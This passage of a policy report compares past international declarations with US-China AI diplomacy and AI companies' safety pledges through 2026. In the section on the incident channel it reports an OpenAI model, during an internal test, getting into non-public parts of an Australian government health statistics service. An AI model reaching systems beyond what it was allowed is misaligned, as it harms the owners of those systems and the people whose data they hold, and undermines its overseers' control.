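Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, cites figures from the security company FireEye showing that intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. China reached a similar understanding with Britain, and the G20 adopted almost the same wording within two months of the U.S.-China deal. By August 2016 the United States and China had a working hotline on cybercrime.

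FireEye itself doubted that the understanding deserved much credit. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups and found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, with a further drop just before Xi's visit. But FedScoop, reporting the same data, said that the deal had notably accelerated the decline.

It is also uncertain how far theft fell, because FireEye could see only what its own customers and investigations revealed, and a company robbed by a skilled intruder may never know. Thirteen groups were still breaking into corporate networks after the summit. One collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, which could have helped an army or a competitor. Some hackers may have switched to Russian targets. Another security company, Kaspersky, reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and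 aviation firms nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

Easily detected, large-scale theft from American companies probably fell for a time, but the reason is less certain. The decline began within weeks of the indictments, which fits the view that Xi was responding to penalties, but it also coincided with his reorganisation of the army. In either case, the decline began before the declaration, much as IMF members had usually lifted their payment restrictions before accepting Article VIII.

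The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, and officials accused Beijing of breaking its word. Burke suggests that Xi may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or may have seen it as a personal bargain with Obama that ended when Trump took office. The undefined line between commercial and national-security spying also gave Chinese officials an excuse, since many technologies have both civilian and military uses. Trump's administration weakened the distinction further by arguing that economic security was national security.

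### The statement on nuclear war, 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In their *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022), they also repeated that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or at anyone else, promised to keep to their arms control agreements and said they wanted to avoid military confrontations.

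Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. According to the PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), Russia proposed that all five powers adopt it, and the five planned to present it at a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons were going to criticise them there for failing to disarm. The sentence required no change to any weapon or plan. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the Moscow-based centre, said it was banal for the five to say that nuclear war was bad, but that it would be worrying if they could not.

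When the statement came out, about 100,000 Russian troops were already at Ukraine's border, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*. Russia invaded 52 days after the statement, and three days later President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. The United States suspended strategic stability talks with Russia. In August, Russia declined to resume inspections under the two countries' last treaty on nuclear arsenals, according to SIPRI's *Nuclear disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation* (2023), and later that month it blocked agreement at the review conference.

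Russia did not technically break the central promise, since it invaded a country without nuclear weapons and nobody has fought a nuclear war. But fear of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for decades before 2022, so Russia's compliance does not show that the statement constrained it. The promise about targeting is even weaker evidence, because outsiders cannot see where a missile is aimed and crews can change its target in minutes. Anyone who had taken the statement as a sign that Russia meant to avoid confrontation would have been proved wrong within two months.

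Officials of the five powers kept talking after the statement. They met in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai in 2024, and Britain, which took the chair in September 2025, had convened two more meetings by that December, according to documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). But these talks began in 2009, long before the statement. One of their main projects was a glossary of nuclear terms, much like the one American and Chinese experts later attempted for AI.

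### What the cases have in common

The ratings below are matters of judgement, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

| Case | Precision | Could outsiders see a breach? | Domestic users | Reciprocity | Penalties | Value of what states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | Low | Often | Many in freer countries | Very little | Criticism | Little at first |
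| Helsinki, human rights | Moderate | Often, through dissidents | Few, but persistent | Some, through linked security talks | Criticism at conferences | More than Soviet leaders expected |
| Weapons in space | High | Only in part | Hardly any | Strong | A reply in kind | Little |
| Driftnets | High | Usually | American campaigners | Weak | Port bans and trade sanctions | One modest industry |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Rarely | None in the Soviet Union | Weak | Almost none | Little for Washington, much for Moscow |
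| Commercial hacking | Low at the boundary | Sometimes, and late | None in China | Weak | Indictments and threatened sanctions | Considerable for China |
| Statement on nuclear war | Low | Use, yes; plans, no | Hardly any | Strong against nuclear use | Retaliation for nuclear use | Almost nothing |

In these cases, whether a commitment was legally binding explains very little about whether it changed what states did. The biological weapons treaty failed worst, while the nonbinding driftnet resolution changed conduct fastest. Precise wording is not enough either, because a clearer definition of a biological weapon would not have helped anyone find out what a closed Soviet laboratory was doing.

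Two routes to success recur. Rivals kept weapons out of orbit because they were giving up little and could respond to a breach by doing the same. In the driftnet and Helsinki cases, reluctant governments had to give up something they valued, and people outside those governments could see breaches and make them awkward or expensive. The Universal Declaration fits this pattern less well, since its supporters obtained a binding text long before they had much power over anyone's conduct.

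Three of the four successes also had a planned next step. The Universal Declaration had a commission with a treaty to draft, Helsinki had a follow-up conference, and the driftnet resolution had a deadline and a report to the General Assembly. The 1963 resolution on space succeeded without one. A next step may have helped the other three, but it did not guarantee success. The Biological Weapons Convention has had review conferences since 1980, and they did not uncover the Soviet programme.

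The hacking case suggests that penalties work while a government believes they will be imposed, and perhaps not much longer. It is also the closest of the seven cases to AI, because the same two rivals made a promise about software, the limits of that promise were vague, and compliance was hard to observe. The case gives some reason to hope that pressure from one side can produce results within a year or two, but little reason to expect them to last.

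### Why famous cases mislead

This section covers these seven cases because people remember them, and people remember declarations that either changed something or failed spectacularly. The cases are therefore not a random sample. Suppose that states issued 1,000 declarations, of which 20 gained real force, and that historians still discuss ten of those 20 and ten of the other 980. Half of the declarations historians discuss would be successes, although only 2% of all declarations succeeded. The UN General Assembly adopts hundreds of resolutions a year, so the number of forgotten declarations is large.

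Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of six conditions. The driftnet moratorium had precise rules, visible breaches, campaigners and sanctions all at once, and no comparison in the table shows which of these it needed. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a new declaration than as a formula for predicting its success.

Declarations also took widely varying times to have an effect, which makes the record harder to interpret. The driftnet moratorium took effect three years after the first resolution, and the space ban became a treaty in just under four. The military promises made at Helsinki were not backed by compulsory inspections until eleven years later, the human rights promises took about fourteen years to gain much force in the Soviet bloc, and the Universal Declaration took 28 to produce covenants in force. In 1955, seven years after the Universal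 Declaration, the United States had rejected the planned covenant and no treaty was in sight. In 1982, seven years after Helsinki, the Moscow monitoring group was closing down. The G20's AI principles reached the same age in 2026, so a lack of visible results by now would not prove that they will never have any. It would mean they are moving more slowly than the driftnet and space declarations, whose sponsors had set a deadline or already agreed on what they wanted.

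## The diplomatic record: what followed AI declarations between rivals

Since 2019 the United States and China have jointly endorsed five of the main international texts on AI. In that time their officials have held two known rounds of formal talks on the subject, one in 2024 and one in 2026. These events are few enough to examine individually, along with what each government was doing to the other at the time.

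### Ten texts in seven years

The last column of the table lists what happened next between the two governments, whether or not the declaration contributed to it.

| Date | Text | United States | China | What came next between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | No official AI talks for almost five years |
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation | Not a member | Adopted | Nothing specific to AI |
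| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | China stayed out of the next text in the series |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Biden and Xi agreed two weeks later to hold talks |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored | The United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in July |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Endorsed | Did not join | No second round of the Geneva talks |
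| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Endorsed | Did not join | Statement on nuclear weapons two months later |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive AI | Declined | Endorsed | Official talks stayed suspended |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | Declined | Declined | Spoken understanding on military AI nine months later |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Agreement in May to resume talks |

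Endorsements and cooperation often moved in opposite directions. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A week later, at the summit in Seoul, China declined to join an AI safety statement that 27 other countries and the European Union supported. In February 2026 both governments declined to endorse a declaration on military AI, but by November they were reportedly agreeing in private about military AI.

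China may have stayed out of the Seoul statement because the text demanded more than the Bletchley declaration did. At Bletchley, governments had only resolved to identify risks and act on them as appropriate. In Seoul, ministers also undertook to work on thresholds at which risks would be severe unless developers took precautions. Downs and his colleagues would expect a more demanding text to lose members. But China has often objected to AI rules drafted by a group of mostly Western governments, which would explain its absence equally well.

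The American refusal to sign the Paris statement is also a poor measure of concern for safety, because the statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use. Britain also declined to sign, objecting that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. But it was running one of the best-funded government institutes for testing AI models at the time. China endorsed the statement, so ranking the three governments by their signatures would have put it above Britain despite Britain's safety testing.

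A year later the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which more than 80 countries and organisations supported. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration created no governing authority.

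The United Nations has since offered both governments a permanent forum. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the meeting should discuss. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety first. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and trained staff. That ranking is probably a better guide to what most governments want from AI diplomacy than the safety language they have endorsed.

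The United States and China have also been recruiting other countries to their own AI initiatives. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host. Neither rival is part of the other's group, although each is the only country whose restraint would make much difference to the other. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

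### Military texts and votes

The two governments have moved furthest apart in public on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, whose texts lost support as they became more specific. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries including both rivals endorsed a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the declaration, and neither rival was among them.

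Votes in the UN General Assembly are slightly better evidence than summit statements, because a government has to take a position on wording that somebody else wrote. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia and India voted against. A year later only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader resolution on military AI. But when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on autonomous weapons in November 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against, and the result was 156 to 5.

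That month the same committee passed a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. Only a year before, the United States had joined China in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The US vote does not mean that this policy had changed, since Congress had by then written it into law, and nuclear powers routinely oppose resolutions in which other states tell them how to run their arsenals. Russia's record is clearer, because it endorsed the G20 principles in 2019 and has since voted against nearly every UN text that would apply similar ideas to weapons.

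Talks on a treaty governing autonomous weapons have made little progress. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Their 2021 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A group of experts then had until the next conference, scheduled for mid-November 2026, to propose the elements of an agreement. The convention works by consensus, so a single member, such as Russia, India or the United States, can block a proposal.

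The American rule on human judgment may be changing. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Officials who want fewer restrictions now have some say over what the United States means by human control, whatever it meant in 2024.

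### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The resulting talks lasted a single day, in Geneva the following May, and produced no joint statement. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. On the day of the talks, the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars.

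The more substantial result came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded the agreement in their own written accounts, which they did not do for Shenzhen two years later. There is little sign that either government did anything differently afterwards. The 2022 US nuclear policy review had already required a human in the loop for such decisions. China had not stated the principle so plainly before, so its agreement gave new information about Chinese policy, though outsiders cannot verify it.

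The talks then stopped, and according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a second round never reached the agenda after Trump took office in early 2025. Fudan's analysts in Shanghai have an obvious reason to blame Washington, but the American refusal in Paris that February supports their account. Neither government withdrew from the G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration or the Lima statement during the gap.

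### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, poultry and North Korea, but does not mention AI. Four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American account in a television interview during the visit. He promised a "protocol" on best practices that would keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. As Fudan University points out, this covered terrorists and criminals but left out what the two states might do to each other. Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended the same focus a year earlier because it avoided that subject.

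The first session took place in September, on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Communist Party-controlled Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as placing the session within the eighth round of trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise describes the wider consultations as concerned with economic and trade issues. The ministry called the session the "first dialogue", but it was the first only on the trade track, since the Geneva dialogue took place two years earlier. The trade officials were already meeting regularly, which made it practical to add AI to their talks, but doing so also tied discussion of accidents to discussion of tariffs.

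After the summit both governments published lists of results. China's list, reproduced in full in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight items, after tariffs and drug enforcement. Under it, the two governments would set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's version is nearly identical. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it promised the next meeting "by" November and added that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", whereas the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

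That trivial disagreement about a name shows that officials wrote the two accounts separately, yet both describe the same dialogue and the same channel. The dialogue and the channel are the best documented of the AI commitments the two governments made in 2026.

The lists also mention the armed forces. According to China's list, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The ABC News report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but it quotes analysts who thought the working groups worthwhile.

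Chinese officials then described the dialogue as one part of a larger effort to govern AI worldwide. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said that the United Nations should be the main channel. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that a month later, in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. Both governments want the dialogue, but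 Beijing sees it as a start on global rules and Washington sees it as an alternative to them.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The November meeting left a thinner record. Trump spoke of guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

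Bessent, whom AsiaOne quoted at length, stated two different rules in one sentence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The jammed drone described earlier would break the first rule but not the second. Because the agreement is unwritten, there is no text to show which rule Xi accepted, or whether he accepted either in those terms.

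Spoken commitments between rivals can have value. In the nuclear withdrawals of 1991, each president publicly announced what his own forces would give up, and the other side could watch for it. Xi has made no comparable announcement. He has often said that AI should stay under human control, so Chinese officials could honestly say they agreed with Bessent without having promised him anything new.

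### The November exchange and the incident channel

The September lists contained two promises that anyone could check by the end of the year. The first was an exchange on AI, due in November, and there is little public evidence that it took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no date for it. Bessent expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which was in China's public summary. Trump and Xi did discuss AI on 19 November, which could count as the exchange on a generous reading. Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of officials. They may have held one quietly, or it may have been postponed to the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where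 the presidents are due to meet again.

The U.S.-China alert channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, the same outlet found that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after an alert. There is no public sign that anyone has used or tested it since.

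Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the link working by 30 August, ten weeks later. The AI channel reached the ten-week mark on 5 December 2026. The comparison slightly favours the 1963 agreement, because a hotline for leaders needs no definition of a crisis, whereas an incident channel is of little use until both sides know what to report. But the 1963 agreement also came with an annex listing the cable route and equipment, and nothing comparable has appeared for the AI channel.

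The definition matters because an AI accident can look like an attack. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the server had been in Shanghai, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion from American computers into a government system and could not have told a runaway test from espionage. A prompt message might have settled the matter, if they believed it. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so a technical event could be mistaken for an attack. An American government that really was spying would also have reason to call it an accident, so the channel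 will need to do more than carry messages.

### Grades

The two governments are not known to have gone beyond talks, the first step on the five-step yardstick from the beginning. The remaining steps are a working channel, exchanged safety information, accepted limits, and verified restraint.

| Event | What the two sides did | Step reached | What a higher grade would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials met for a day | 1 | A standing contact, or a second meeting |
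| Lima, November 2024 | Leaders affirmed human control of nuclear use | 1 | Evidence that one side gave up a plan |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Leaders discussed AI and agreed to resume talks | 1 | The talks themselves, which came in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Officials met; leaders agreed on a channel | 1 | Staff at both ends and a test message |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Leaders discussed AI; Bessent described a military understanding | 1 | A text, and a change in either side's plans |

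The Lima commitment is the hardest to grade because nobody outside the Chinese military can know whether its planners gave anything up, and a commitment should not get credit for sacrifices that outsiders cannot verify. The incident channel is the closest to moving up, and it needs only a single real warning to reach the third step.

The grades also leave out an increase in official contact, which counts in the governments' favour. The governments held no official talks on AI from Geneva until the spring of 2026, but their presidents, ministers and trade negotiators discussed it repeatedly in the following six months. Frequent meetings do not amount to cooperation on safety, but the Helsinki process also seemed to produce only meetings for its first several years.

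### The same weeks in chips

Chip policy can be compared with the diplomatic record, and its timing fits poorly with the view that the declarations signaled a general improvement in relations.

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips on 17 October 2023, two weeks before China's vice-minister of science attended the Bletchley summit. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima statement, it restricted advanced memory chips and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department acted against overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent the computing power they can't buy.

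The Beijing summit was the only exception. During Trump's visit, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, a second-tier Nvidia chip. The offer was unrelated to safety. According to Fudan University, American rules required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which Chinese officials suspected would allow tampering. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

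Talks can still be useful while controls are in place. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on missiles while building more of them, and two governments can compete over who has the best models while agreeing that neither wants an accident. The cases show only that endorsing principles has not softened conduct where these two interests conflict. In three of the four cases, American officials imposed restrictions within about two weeks of a friendly text or meeting, and they do not seem to have considered the text an obstacle.

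Chinese suspicion of safety talks follows from this. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. She argues that the talks have to be kept separate from the economic contest. The two governments have instead placed them within the trade consultations.

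### Why the talks reopened

Two explanations could account for the 2026 opening. Years of shared principles may have made cooperation easier, and the governments eventually acted on what they had said. Alternatively, the principles may have had no effect, and a new development in the technology led to the opening. We can test these explanations against each other, but only weakly.

The timing of the talks between the US and China is weak evidence that shared principles prompted them. Biden and Xi agreed to talk two weeks after Bletchley, and Trump and Xi agreed to resume three months after New Delhi. But both governments endorsed joint texts so often that about half of the roughly 46 months between the Hague summit of February 2023 and early December 2026 fall within six months after one. If the texts had no influence, both agreements would still have fallen in such a period about a quarter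 of the time. Timing is even weaker evidence that advances in AI capabilities prompted the talks, because developers release a stronger model every few weeks and any meeting will come shortly after a release.

The gap in 2025 is more useful. The two governments did not talk that year, although every principle both had endorsed by 2024 was still in place, so those principles can't by themselves explain changes in whether they talked. The New Delhi declaration was new, but it contained little about safety, and the American delegation spent the summit rejecting international governance of AI. The gap also counts against a simple version of the other explanation, since models improved greatly during 2025 and the governments still did not talk.

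American officials' statements at the time suggest that they were responding to advances in AI capabilities. Before the Beijing summit, Bessent said in an interview quoted by Fudan's analysts that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". His stated worry was that criminals or terrorists would get hold of such models. The agenda he later described, with incident alerts and checks before release, directly addresses that worry. It has little to do with fairness, transparency or inclusive growth, and none of the texts that both governments had endorsed proposed a hotline between them.

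Incidents and warnings explain less than capabilities do, because most of the well-known ones came after the reopening in May and so cannot have caused it. The Australian intrusion happened in June, a month after the presidents agreed to talk. In September, Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI said it was easing its own pace and called on governments to establish secure channels for sharing emerging threats. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes these statements as helping to set the stage for the Washington summit, and they could well have influenced the incident channel.

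The second explanation also fits Washington much better than Beijing. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay that China's minister of state security published in September. Its first concern was the danger to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations, and its second was cyber threats. It did not mention human extinction. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. If Chinese leaders did not fear their own models, something else brought China to the talks.

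China may already have been willing to talk. It had endorsed the Paris statement, proposed an international organisation and, by Fudan's account, was not the side that let the dialogue lapse. We therefore mainly need to explain why Washington changed its mind. Each side's explanation flatters itself. Bessent said that the United States could talk because "we are in the lead". Chinese commentators summarised by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington asked for talks because it feared losing the lead. Both explanations are about power and capabilities, and neither mentions a declaration.

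A third explanation, that easing trade tensions made the talks possible, fits the dates at least as well. The two countries fought a trade war in 2025 and agreed to a truce that autumn. The dialogue resumed half a year later under the Treasury secretary who runs the trade talks, and it first met during a round of those talks. Perhaps any shared problem would have made the agenda once the presidents were visiting each other. The truce made talks possible and the new models probably made AI worth raising, so these two explanations are largely compatible.

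That leaves a small role for the principles, best supported by the phrase "human control". Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump has discarded most of Biden's AI policy, yet his Treasury secretary returned from Shenzhen and presented a wider version of the idea as a major achievement. The earlier statement may have made the idea easy to agree on, because Chinese officials had already approved a version of the wording and neither side had to guess the other's reaction. The phrase might also have come up anyway, since almost everyone proposes it first when discussing AI and weapons.

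This analysis rests on one pair of rivals, two openings and one long interruption. No statistical method can separate three explanations with two cases, and a single memoir by someone who was in the room could overturn the ranking given here. The expiry of the trade truce in January 2027 may provide the next evidence. If the truce lapses and officials keep meeting about AI, the dialogue will have gained some support independent of the truce. It was probably a by-product of the tariff talks if both stop together.

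## Company pledges and joint research: evidence from below the level of governments

The official record covers one pair of governments and a handful of meetings, but companies and scientists offer more cases. AI developers have made many public promises since 2023, some of which are easy to check. American and Chinese researchers have long worked together without a treaty.

### The White House pledges

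In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of flaws, to protect model weights from theft and to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

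Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all 16 companies. On weight security, for instance, they asked whether a company protected its weights with cybersecurity measures, had a programme to detect disloyal insiders and limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two scorers worked separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

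The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. Half of them made no such models, so many passed by default, but the eight that did still averaged 84%. Security for model weights scored lowest, averaging 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have good security but keep the details private so as not to help attackers. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the next-lowest score, 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, because a company that offers a reward for finding flaws has a strong reason to advertise it.

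The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better, in which case the gap would reflect screening. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the audit can't show whether the pledges changed their behavior.

### A promise with a deadline

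According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies that made these commitments in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

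Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. An undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also names the French company Mistral and the American company Inflection as lacking one, so the failure was not limited to Chinese companies.

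Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself. Sources have disagreed about whether it kept its promise. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published. The next edition of the same review, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), lists it as unpublished, as do the other trackers.

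The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3. Grouping the companies by what they did about the Seoul commitments gives these averages:

| Seoul commitments | Companies | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and published a framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 1.8 |
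| Signed but published none | Z.ai, Mistral | 0.6 |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.7 |

Companies that signed a pledge and did nothing more scored about the same as companies that never signed. Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, scored 0.87. Publishing a safety framework seems to be a better predictor of a high score, but the comparison is partly circular, because the experts who scored the companies also graded their frameworks, and it covers only nine companies. xAI published a framework and still received an F overall.

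Z.ai's chief executive was also the only head of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Yet Z.ai had not produced a document it promised in 2024.

Companies kept their specific promise to publish safety frameworks, but the frameworks are vague and commit them to rather little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. That is a harsh standard for a young industry, but a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most frameworks say the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate".

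Companies have retreated most from their most demanding pledge, which was to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped this pledge, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support a pause if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. This position fits an assurance problem, in which each party is willing to cooperate if it is confident the others will, but it is also convenient for a company that expects no such agreement. Both companies did announce in September that they were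 slowing down somewhat, so the weaker wording has not ruled out restraint.

### Whether precision helped

Companies did not reliably keep precise, checkable promises more often than vague ones. Twelve of 20 companies published the framework they had promised, which was an easy and unambiguous task. Offering rewards for reported flaws is just as unambiguous, but companies did badly at it. All 16 companies in the White House audit reported what their models could do, but these reports also serve as advertising. Only two earned the point for the much vaguer promise to "empower" their trust and safety teams. How well a promise suited the company seems to explain these results at least as well as how clearly it was worded.

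When a pledge is precise, a failure to keep it is hard to deny. If there is no document, nobody can argue that Mistral published a framework. A pledge to protect children is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A critic could reasonably have withheld the point, but Meta would then have had grounds to complain.

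### Pledges by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments of their own. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among them. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) concludes from the close similarity in wording that the drafters probably used the Seoul text as a model. Both sets of companies promised adversarial testing and openness about what their models can do. The Chinese text has more about data security and open-source models and less about red lines, the dangers that should stop a project. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy.

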